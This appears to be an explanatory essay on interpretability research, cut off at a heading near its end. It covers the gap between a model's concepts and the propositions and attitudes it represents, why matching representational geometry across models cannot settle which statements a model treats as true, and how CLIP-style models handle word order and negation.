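# Concepts and propositions in interpretability: why matched geometry does not show that a model represents a statement as false

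## Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand, often by examining the numbers inside the system while it runs. Some of its methods can show that a language model has a concept of Paris, or of one place lying north of another, but this does not show what the model represents about Paris. The true sentence "Paris is north of Rome" and the false sentence "Rome is north of Paris" use the same three concepts. A researcher who finds Paris, Rome and *north of* active inside a model therefore does not yet know which of the two sentences the model has just processed, or whether the model represents it as true.

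"Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is not north of Paris" are true, while "Rome is north of Paris" and "Paris is not north of Rome" are false. Swapping the cities reverses the truth value, as does inserting "not", and doing both restores it. Neither word order nor the presence of "not" is therefore enough alone to sort the four sentences into true and false. The two true sentences are not equivalent, because if Paris and Rome lay on the same latitude, "Rome is not north of Paris" would still be true but "Paris is north of Rome" would be false.

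### From concepts to propositions

A concept is a representation of an object, a property or a relation, such as *Paris*, *large* or *north of*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept more broadly as any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. It allows that a network may have concepts that people have no word for. One word can also express different concepts, as "bank" does in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers. On either definition, a concept such as *Paris* is neither true nor false by itself.

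Truth and falsity belong to propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, as distinct from the sentence itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of "The earth moves", which expresses the same proposition as the Italian "La terra si muove", so Galileo and a modern English speaker can believe the same thing. An internal state that responds only to a particular string of words is therefore a poor candidate for representing a proposition. Each proposition also has a truth condition, which is the way the world must be for the proposition to be true. Someone can grasp the truth condition of "Rome is north of Paris" without knowing its truth value.

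On one standard view, propositions have parts, which correspond roughly to the parts of the sentences that express them. For example, "Rome is north of Paris" expresses a structure in which *north of* relates Rome to Paris, in that order. A rival view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which it is true. On this view, a proposition has no concepts as parts, and "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Paris" express the same proposition.

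In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses the difference between concepts and propositions to classify interpretability research. Some of this research is algorithmic and studies the steps by which a network computes its output. Other research is representational and studies what the network's internal states stand for. Chalmers divides representational research into two kinds. Conceptual interpretability aims to identify the concepts a system is using, such as *cat*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability aims to identify the system's attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large.

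He argues that the conceptual kind is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and we can't tell which from the two concepts alone. These are commands, which are not strictly true or false, but the same problem arises for the propositions that humans will be killed and that they will not.

A more complete list of concepts would not distinguish the two sentences about Paris and Rome, which contain the same concepts and differ only in how those concepts fit together. It could help somewhat with Chalmers's example, where a better method might also have found *not*, but only if one also knows what the "not" applies to.

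### Attitudes

Two systems can represent the same proposition and use it in different ways. Galileo believes that the earth moves, another person fears that it does, and a third hopes that it does. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes. Other attitudes include desire, intention, supposition (taking something as given for the sake of argument) and credence, or degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today assigns rain a subjective probability of one in four.

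The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts attitudes by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it does not, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire, which otherwise goes unsatisfied. This is why it matters for AI safety whether a system believes a proposition or desires it. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, even though the proposition may be the same. He therefore holds that finding the proposition is not enough. If a system represents that members of some group are unsuccessful, this could be its model of the world, its goal, or a premise it has adopted for an "if … then" inference.

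Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, because many hold that only things with minds have them. Chalmers avoids the dispute by working with "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them in a very thin form, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when they are inactive. In a neural network, the occurrent ones would lie in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights, the connection strengths fixed by training. A study that records a model's activations while it processes "Rome is north of Paris" bears most directly on what the model represents at that moment, and only indirectly on what it has stored about European geography. Chalmers's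 long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes.

### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer the network holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. This list is the **activation vector**. In a transformer it is usually the state of the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output:

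h(layer ℓ) = h(input) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

Some of these additions come from attention, the component that moves information between tokens, so the vector at the last word of "Rome is north of Paris" can carry information about Rome.

An activation vector is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A **feature** is a direction in that space that researchers interpret as representing something. If φ is the direction for Paris, the product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation vector h, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's output towards Paris. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions in this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts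 that occupy more complicated shapes. Researchers nonetheless now usually study directions instead of single neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from activation vectors. Researchers collect vectors for sentences already labeled for the property, such as whether they mention Rome, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for vectors h in one group and negative for those in the other. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A small difference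 suggests that the real probe's accuracy is due more to the probe than to the model.

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, produces a list of features without being told in advance what to seek. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + z₃φ₃ + …

Here almost all the weights z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the reconstructed vector. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps few features active. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The best-known example, which Chalmers discusses at length, is Templeton and colleagues' 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their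 largest SAE had a dictionary of 34 million features, including one that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

In an **intervention**, researchers change an activation and observe what the model then does. One technique is to amplify a feature. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the bridge feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Another is to delete what a probe reads by replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes the part of h along the probe's direction w. A third, activation patching, copies part of an activation from the processing of one sentence into the processing of another. If the output changes as one would expect given the supposed content, this is evidence that the model uses the information. The absence of a change is weaker evidence that the model does not use it, because the model may hold the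 same information elsewhere.

### Vehicle and content

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that the word "feature" can cause confusion. Researchers sometimes use it for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. A vector that serves as a vehicle has a length, a direction and a distance from other vectors, but it does not have the latitude of a city it represents, and it is not itself true or false. If a vector represents that Rome is north of Paris, its content is false because Rome is south of Paris.

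Which contents a model represents (facts about cities, for example, or only statistics about the words for them) is a separate question from which internal states carry those contents. Answering one may leave the other unanswered.

Most theories of representation connect a vehicle with its content by appealing to the information the vehicle carries, to the use the system makes of it, or to both. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) consider the hypothesis that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To test for information, researchers would first train a probe to read the subject's number from the activations. To test for use, they would then remove that information and check whether the model starts to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects.

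Passing both tests is not enough for representation in the full sense, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest looking at the model's mistakes. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations in that case, and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the model plausibly misrepresented the subject. They call this evidence defeasible. It also presupposes a theory of what the state has the function of representing, which they would typically base on the model's training history.

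Any claim about what a model represents as false must allow for the model being wrong. "Rome is north of Paris" is false, but a badly informed model might represent it as true. When a model is right about a statement, a state that tracks the statement's actual truth value looks the same as one that tracks what the model represents as true, so we need statements the model gets wrong to distinguish them.

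Vehicles for whole propositions raise a question that vehicles for single concepts do not, and Williams and colleagues list it among the field's open questions: "(how) do models construct propositional representations out of sub-propositional representations?" The bracketed "how" allows that models may not do this at all. A network could in principle keep a separate vehicle for each proposition, with no reusable parts. Chalmers allows that a few SAE features may work like this, such as one that seems to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out the possibility that all propositions are represented this way. The number of possible propositions supports him, since a thousand place names yield 999,000 different statements of the form "X is north of Y", even without negation or a second relation.

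Another argument, an old one, starts from the fact that related abilities occur together. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul", in Millière and Buckner's example, can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation is that meanings are compositional: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either could not account for this or could do so only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing system. Whether today's language models escape that dilemma is still disputed. If they do build propositions out of parts, something in the activations has to mark which concept plays which role. This is called binding, and researchers have found candidate mechanisms for it in several models.

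### The parts of a single claim

The claim that a model represents "Rome is north of Paris" as false contains four claims, each of which settles a distinction that the other three leave open.

| Part | What it settles | A contrast that turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents | Which concepts the model is representing | Rome, Paris and *north of*, or Rome, Berlin and *north of* |
| Arrangement | Which concept has which role, and what any "not" applies to | Rome north of Paris, or Paris north of Rome |
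| Truth value | Whether the model represents the resulting proposition as true or as false | "Rome is north of Paris" as false, or the same proposition as true |
| Attitude | What stance the model takes towards the proposition | Disbelieving it, or rejecting it only within a story |

The concepts in a proposition and their arrangement need separate evidence. Probes and SAEs can provide evidence for the concepts, especially when interventions support the results. But finding that Rome, Paris and *north of* are all active does not show whether the model represents Rome as north of Paris or Paris as north of Rome. To establish the arrangement, researchers need a measurement that differs between the two orders, and preferably an intervention that swaps the cities' roles without changing the concepts.

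Knowing the arrangement tells us which proposition the model represents, but not whether the model represents it as true. A direction in activation space that separates "Paris is north of Rome" from "Rome is north of Paris" could be a truth direction, and researchers have reported a number of candidates. It could also reflect only that one sentence is more common than the other in the training text. We can use the four sentences at the start for a minimal check. A state that marks truth should group "Paris is north of Rome" with "Rome is not north of Paris" and separate them from the other two, and the same pattern should hold for other places and relations.

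The last two rows of the table should stay separate because, as supposition shows, representing a proposition as false is not the same as disbelieving it. A user might ask a model to suppose that Rome is north of Paris and to say which city would then probably have the colder winters. To answer well, the model has to treat the proposition as true throughout the argument, while still being able to say, if asked directly, that it is false. An internal state that switches to "true" under the supposition would therefore be a poor guide to what the model believes, even though it may be an excellent guide to what the model is taking for granted at that point.

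The evidence may also fail to settle which attitudes a model has. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson: if attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of them may fit all the evidence equally well. If so, the table's last row may have no single correct entry. The argument depends on that view of attitudes, and someone who thinks internal mechanisms determine attitudes more directly can resist it.

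## What matching two geometries shows, and what it leaves undetermined

Two language models can produce very different activation vectors for the same sentence. One vector may have 768 entries and the other 4,096, and even when the lengths match, the fifth entry in one model has no special connection with the fifth entry in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations within each model, checking whether sentences that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. A system's **representational geometry** is the pattern of distances and angles among its activation vectors, and **geometric alignment** is agreement between two such patterns.

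Some researchers take growing alignment as a sign that models are arriving at a common picture of the world. If they are right, we might be able to learn what a model represents about Paris and Rome by matching its geometry to that of a system we already understand. Whether this would work depends on what the measures of alignment can detect.

### Measuring alignment

Suppose two models receive the same n items, such as sentences. The first produces the vectors x₁, …, xₙ and the second the vectors y₁, …, yₙ. **Representational similarity analysis**, or RSA, starts with the distances inside each model and then correlates the two sets of distances:

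RSA = correlation between ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j

Four sentences give six pairwise distances, and a thousand give 499,500. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method, known as RSA, for neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model should correspond to which channel of a brain recording. The size of a distance table depends only on the number of items, so RSA can compare systems with any number of dimensions. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) used it to compare networks with brain activity, measuring distance as 1 minus the correlation between two patterns. Other versions use the angle between vectors or correlate ranks.

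**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), uses inner products instead of distances. Stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and subtract the mean of each column. The table XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of items in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results and normalises:

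CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting all of one model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same constant, does not change it.

A different approach looks for a map that carries one space onto the other. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections, which leave distances alone:

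minimise ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I

One can also let Q be any matrix, as in ordinary regression, or train a small network to do the mapping. A more flexible map will usually fit better, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the geometries match, because the map can stretch some directions and squash others. Even a linear map can fit well between two spaces with quite different distances.

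Recent debates about convergence have mostly used a fourth measure, **mutual nearest neighbours**. For each item, researchers list its k closest neighbours in each model and count the share that appear on both lists:

score = average over i of |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both models. The distances to those neighbours may still differ.

### The evidence for convergence

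Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models recover something about the world that produces them.

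Huh and colleagues' best-known test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then computed mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its captions tended to have the same neighbours as the corresponding images. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1 (chance would give about 0.01). They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

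Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods push the inner product of two items' representations towards the items' pointwise mutual information, log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would by chance. If images and sentences both correspond one-to-one to events in the world, training on either should produce the same table of inner products. They acknowledged that real images and sentences don't satisfy this condition, and cited a reviewer's point that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even where the condition holds, training converges on a symmetric table of which events tend to occur together, which is still a geometry and has the same limits as any other.

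Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a more striking result for text alone in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They translated between the spaces of different embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, without any examples of the same text in both spaces. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for each model. Small networks map both sets of vectors into a shared space and out again. Training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from genuine vectors, that return to the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the pairwise relations among vectors.

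To test the translations, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. It was for 82 to 100 per cent of texts, across 20 pairings of five text models. Some pairings were easy because models built on the same underlying network already had nearly compatible spaces. But the method also worked between models with different underlying networks, where untranslated vectors matched no better than chance. It was much weaker with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, where accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1 per cent for some pairings. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. When they cut one side of the data for one pairing to 10,000 vectors, accuracy dropped to 1 per cent. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear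 transformations for the same purpose.

The claim about images and text has fared less well. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures rise with the size of the models even when the representations are unrelated. CKA between two sets of random vectors grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models provide more pairs in which to find a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole analysis many times, and treated the score τ that only 5 per cent of shuffled runs would exceed as the new zero:

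calibrated score = max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17 if τ is 0.4. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near which, but not on how far apart they are.

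In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important contrast is between neighbours and distances, not between local and global structure. They connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links without loops, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links, which span the whole space, also survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the shared links to agree in length, the scores fell and the trend flattened.

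How much a vision model and a language model agree depends on how fine-grained the comparison is. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include anything with wheels. Among 15 million, the nearest neighbours in a vision model are cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions that mention the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. On a separate collection of photographs with long captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58 per cent when measured by RSA, which takes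 the full ordering of distances into account. Vision and language models thus group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied that the captions matter. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human-written ones. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. However, their sets contained only 1,024 items, and Koepke and colleagues agree that images and text align coarsely in sets that small. Even the best alignment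 scores between separately trained vision and language models were only a little above 0.3, well below the roughly 0.5 between models of the same kind.

There is good evidence that text models share a lot of structure and that vision and language models share some. But the studies used captions, questions and passages rather than true statements matched with false ones. Koepke and colleagues note that images, unlike text, do not convey negation or the way words combine. It is unclear what picture would correspond to "Rome is not north of Paris".

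### The reflection argument

Even if every distance in one future model equalled the corresponding distance in another, this would not show that the two models represent the same statements as true.

A complete table of distances between European cities has the same limitation. We can redraw the map from the table, but turning the map upside down changes none of the distances, so we can't tell from them whether Rome is north of Paris.

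This holds in any number of dimensions. Let D² be the table of squared distances among n vectors, and let J = I − 11ᵀ/n, the matrix that subtracts the mean (1 is a column of ones). For centred vectors,

XXᵀ = −½ J D² J

so the distances determine all the inner products. Any other centred arrangement in the same space with the same inner products has the form XQ, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. Centring removes the overall position, which distances don't determine either. A distance table thus fixes an arrangement of points up to rotation, reflection and translation, and no further.

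Now suppose that a model has a truth direction t, a vector of length 1, with true statements at its positive end and false ones at its negative end. Consider the matrix

H = I − 2ttᵀ

which reflects every vector along t and leaves everything perpendicular to t in place. Since tᵀt = 1, we get HᵀH = I − 4ttᵀ + 4ttᵀ = I, and therefore

‖Hx − Hy‖ = ‖x − y‖
t·(Hx) = −t·x

The first line means that every distance survives. According to the second, each statement moves to the opposite end of the truth direction.

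In a small example using the four sentences about Paris and Rome, the first coordinate stands for truth and the second for polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated). Then t = (1, 0), and H changes the sign of the first coordinate.

| Statement | Truth value | Original position | Position after H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is north of Rome | True | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Rome is not north of Paris | True | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
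| Rome is north of Paris | False | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Paris is not north of Rome | False | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) |

In both arrangements, the two true statements are 2 apart, and so are the two false ones. Statements that differ only in truth value are 4 apart, and those that differ in both truth value and polarity are √20 (about 4.47) apart. RSA and CKA give a perfect score of 1, Procrustes analysis finds an exact match, and every statement keeps its nearest neighbour. But "Rome is north of Paris" is in the position in the second arrangement that "Paris is north of Rome" had in the first.

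Suppose model A has the original positions and model B has the reflected ones. In A, later layers treat the positive end as true, so A answers correctly about the four statements. If B's later layers also treat the positive end as true, B gets all four wrong. If they treat the negative end as true, B gets all four right, and the two models use opposite codes for the same thing. The two geometries match perfectly in both cases, so we can't determine from the match which kind of model B is.

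Allowing only rotations does not rule this out if the statements leave some direction of the space unused, because a rotation can then move them exactly as the reflection H does. For example, if we give each statement a third coordinate of 0 and rotate by 180 degrees in the plane of the first and third axes, (2, 1, 0) goes to (−2, 1, 0), which matches the reflection. The restriction would exclude H in two dimensions, but activation spaces have thousands.

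### What breaks the tie

In practice, we can usually supplement the distances with a few statements whose truth value we already know. If "two plus two is four" and other obvious truths fall at the positive end of t, we will probably conclude that the positive end is for truths. This is a good method, but it relies on the labels to determine which end is which, and they can mislead us if the model is wrong about the labeled statements. Probes that search for a truth direction without labels have the same ambiguity of sign as distances alone.

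The model's later layers can also settle this, as they did for A and B. Suppose a layer computes w·h and the model tends to answer "true" when the result is positive. Then the sign of w·t shows which end the model treats as true, and interventions along t can test this. If we reflect the activations and the weights together, the products stay the same, since (Hw)·(Hh) = w·h, and so does the model's behaviour. If we reflect only the activations, the behaviour will usually change. The content here depends on how the rest of the model uses the vectors. That use is the right kind of evidence, but the arrangement of the vectors alone doesn't provide it.

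A more serious objection is that the true and false statements in the example form groups of the same shape, which real groups need not do. False statements might be more spread out than true ones, because there are many ways to be wrong about where Rome is. Suppose we move "Paris is not north of Rome" from (−2, −1) to (−5, −1). The two false statements are now about 3.6 apart, while the two true ones are still 2 apart. We can then identify the closer pair from the distances alone and look for a closer pair in another model.

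Vec2vec shows that this happens in practice. Without any matched texts, it found the right correspondence for nearly every text in many model pairings. This would have been impossible if the cloud of points had been perfectly symmetrical, because several maps would have fitted equally well. Large collections of natural text are evidently irregular enough to determine one map, or at least to favour it heavily.

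If the two groups of statements have different shapes, we can match each group in one model to its counterpart in another. But the shapes don't show which group contains the true statements. To conclude that the tighter group is the true one, we need the premise that true statements cluster more tightly, and we could only have learned that from labelled statements. A translation between models can identify the true group in the second model only if someone has already established which group is true in the first.

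Logic also treats truth and falsity asymmetrically, but this doesn't show which end of the geometry is the true one. A sentence of the form "p and q" is true only when both parts are true, while a sentence of the form "p or q" is false only when both parts are false. Exchanging true and false throughout therefore turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". The same arrangement of sentences fits two readings: the word "and" means "and", with truth at one end, or it means "or", with truth at the other. English speakers will choose the correct reading by relying on what the word means rather than on the arrangement.

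### An older dispute about similarity and meaning

Philosophers argued about this before large language models existed. From the late 1980s, Paul Churchland defended state-space semantics, the view that the activity of a network's units defines a space and that a concept's content depends on its position in that space relative to other concepts. On this view, *dog* and *wolf* are similar in meaning because they lie close together, and two people share a concept if it has a similar position in both of their spaces.

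Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same axes. If "same axis" means an axis with the same content, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. If it means the same physical neuron, no two brains will share a concept, since no two brains have the same neurons. They suspected that Churchland had only moved the problem of sameness of meaning from concepts to axes.

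Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 with an experiment in which they trained networks on the same categorisation task, with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units. They compared the distances among each network's internal states and found that the arrangements were similar across networks. Distances do not depend on the choice of axes, so this method can compare two spaces without first matching their dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell considered the result a rebuttal of Fodor and Lepore. Their method is also an early version of those that researchers now use on language models, and the paper that introduced CKA to the field lists it among its predecessors.

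The reply succeeds against the demand for identical axes. It does less to show that similar arrangements have the same content, and the reflection argument gives a simple case in which they may not. The experimenters also knew which states to compare because they had presented the same inputs to each network. The comparison therefore relied partly on the link between each state and its input, as we rely on labels to orient a truth direction. Someone who holds that content depends only on relations among states cannot use that link.

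On a related view, representations resemble what they represent in structure, as a map resembles a territory. Townsend (2023), a thesis, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate several accounts of this sort, including Churchland's. These accounts also face the problem of the upside-down map, because if the resemblance is only in the distances, a set of city vectors resembles Europe equally well either way up.

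*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis, one that philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs when an animal sees a horse, but also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and be mistaken in the second case, or it might represent the wider category of horses and cows on dark nights and be correct in both. The correlation between the state and its causes is the same on either reading. Comparing two systems that both have such a state does not help, because their states will match whichever reading is right. The article suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how systems use their representations in a task. This fits with what distinguished models A and B.

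### What a match establishes

Alignment shows that items represented as similar in one system tend to be represented as similar in the other. For example, Huh and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. Such a model has learned something about how colours relate to each other, but the arrangement doesn't show whether the model represents grass as green.

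Shared structure can also be useful, and even dangerous. Jha and colleagues recovered information from private emails using only translated vectors, for up to 80 per cent of the emails in the best pairing. They counted a reconstruction as a success if another language model judged that it revealed something about the original. One email with a subject line about "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as text about an employee's complaint to the public. That is enough to breach privacy, but not to tell who had said what about whom.

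The score also depends on which differences among the items are large. Suppose a model places statements about geography 20 units from statements about cooking, and separates true statements from false ones by 1 unit at right angles to that. The distance between a true geographical statement and a false culinary one is then √401, or about 20.02. In a model that separated the topics in the same way but did not represent truth, the distance would be 20. With many topics in the sample, the two models would have almost identical distance tables and a correlation close to 1.

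Two systems can score high even when they rely on entirely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this for RSA, and argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism may explain why comparisons between deep networks and the primate visual system have produced contradictory results. The risk is greatest when two features are correlated in the test items. Suppose one model places statements by whether they are true, and another by how often similar sentences appear in its training text. If every true statement on the list is common and every false one is rare, the two models will have the same distance tables.

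Architecture can also raise the score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. The paper attributes a substantial part of the similarity to the networks' shared design rather than to anything they had learned. Researchers therefore need to compare a high score with scores from untrained models before treating it as evidence of shared knowledge.

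RSA can also understate how much two networks' computations have in common. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to compute features of varying difficulty. Simple features accounted for more of the variance in the networks' activations, so they influenced RSA more. As a result, two networks that both computed a complicated feature could appear less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) derived a related result mathematically for deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps of ordinary networks. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs, and RSA tracks what the networks compute only if something about the solution forces a unique table of similarities.

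Researchers can solve some of these problems by choosing different items. To separate truth from frequency, they can add popular misconceptions, which are common and false, and obscure facts, which are rare and true. A model that sorts statements by frequency will group the misconceptions with familiar truths, while one that sorts by truth will group them with other falsehoods, unless it has learned the misconceptions as true.

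## Word order and negation in models trained to align images and text

Vision and language models trained separately align only weakly. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to align images and text directly. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and a second, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pushes each picture's vector toward the vector of its own caption. If this match were enough to capture a caption's meaning, CLIP should easily distinguish "a red car and a black ball" from "a black car and a red ball".

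Both vectors have length 1, so the score of a caption for a picture is their inner product, i(picture)·t(caption), which is the cosine of the angle between them. Training is contrastive, meaning that it compares right captions with wrong ones. With a single wrong caption, the quantity to minimise is

loss = log(1 + e^−(s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the right and wrong captions, multiplied by a constant that CLIP learns. If the constant is 100, cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 give a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, while equal cosines give log 2, or about 0.69. In practice CLIP compares each picture with the captions of more than 32,000 others at once. Nearly all of those captions mention different things altogether, so a model can do well by detecting which things are in the picture and ignoring how they fit together.

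### Tests of word order and negation

*Winoground* (2022), an early test, has 400 sets of two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. On one small subset, CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures in 39 per cent of sets, but the right picture for both captions in only 4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People scored 96 and 93 per cent on these tasks. Some sets are hard for reasons other than word order, since on another subset people matched every picture and caption correctly only 41 per cent of the time.

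*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO, a larger collection of tests that includes captions with swapped attributes, and NegCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on such captions. A "bag of words" is a text without its word order, so "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris" are the same bag of words.

Later work tested negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) presents NegBench, which is built from the objects in existing photographs. A language model proposes an absent object for each photograph. If the dataset has no labels, an object detector checks that the object is absent. Templates then turn the result into captions. In one task, the model being tested picks the correct description from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny. In another, it searches for pictures that contain one thing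 and lack another. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) identifies the hardest distractors in such searches, which for "a beach without people" are pictures of beaches with people.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results from several of these tests on the same models, all from 2021 to 2023. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Colour and shape (CLEVR-bind) | Swapped attributes (ARO) | Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | Negation (NegBench, COCO photographs) |
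|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.2 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 72.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| BLIP | 11.1 | 59.4 | 24.4 | 20.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

NegCLIP's extra training helped most on the test that resembles that training, and hardly at all on CLEVR-bind. CLIP scores well above chance on negation but still gets more than half of the items wrong.

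### The impossibility result

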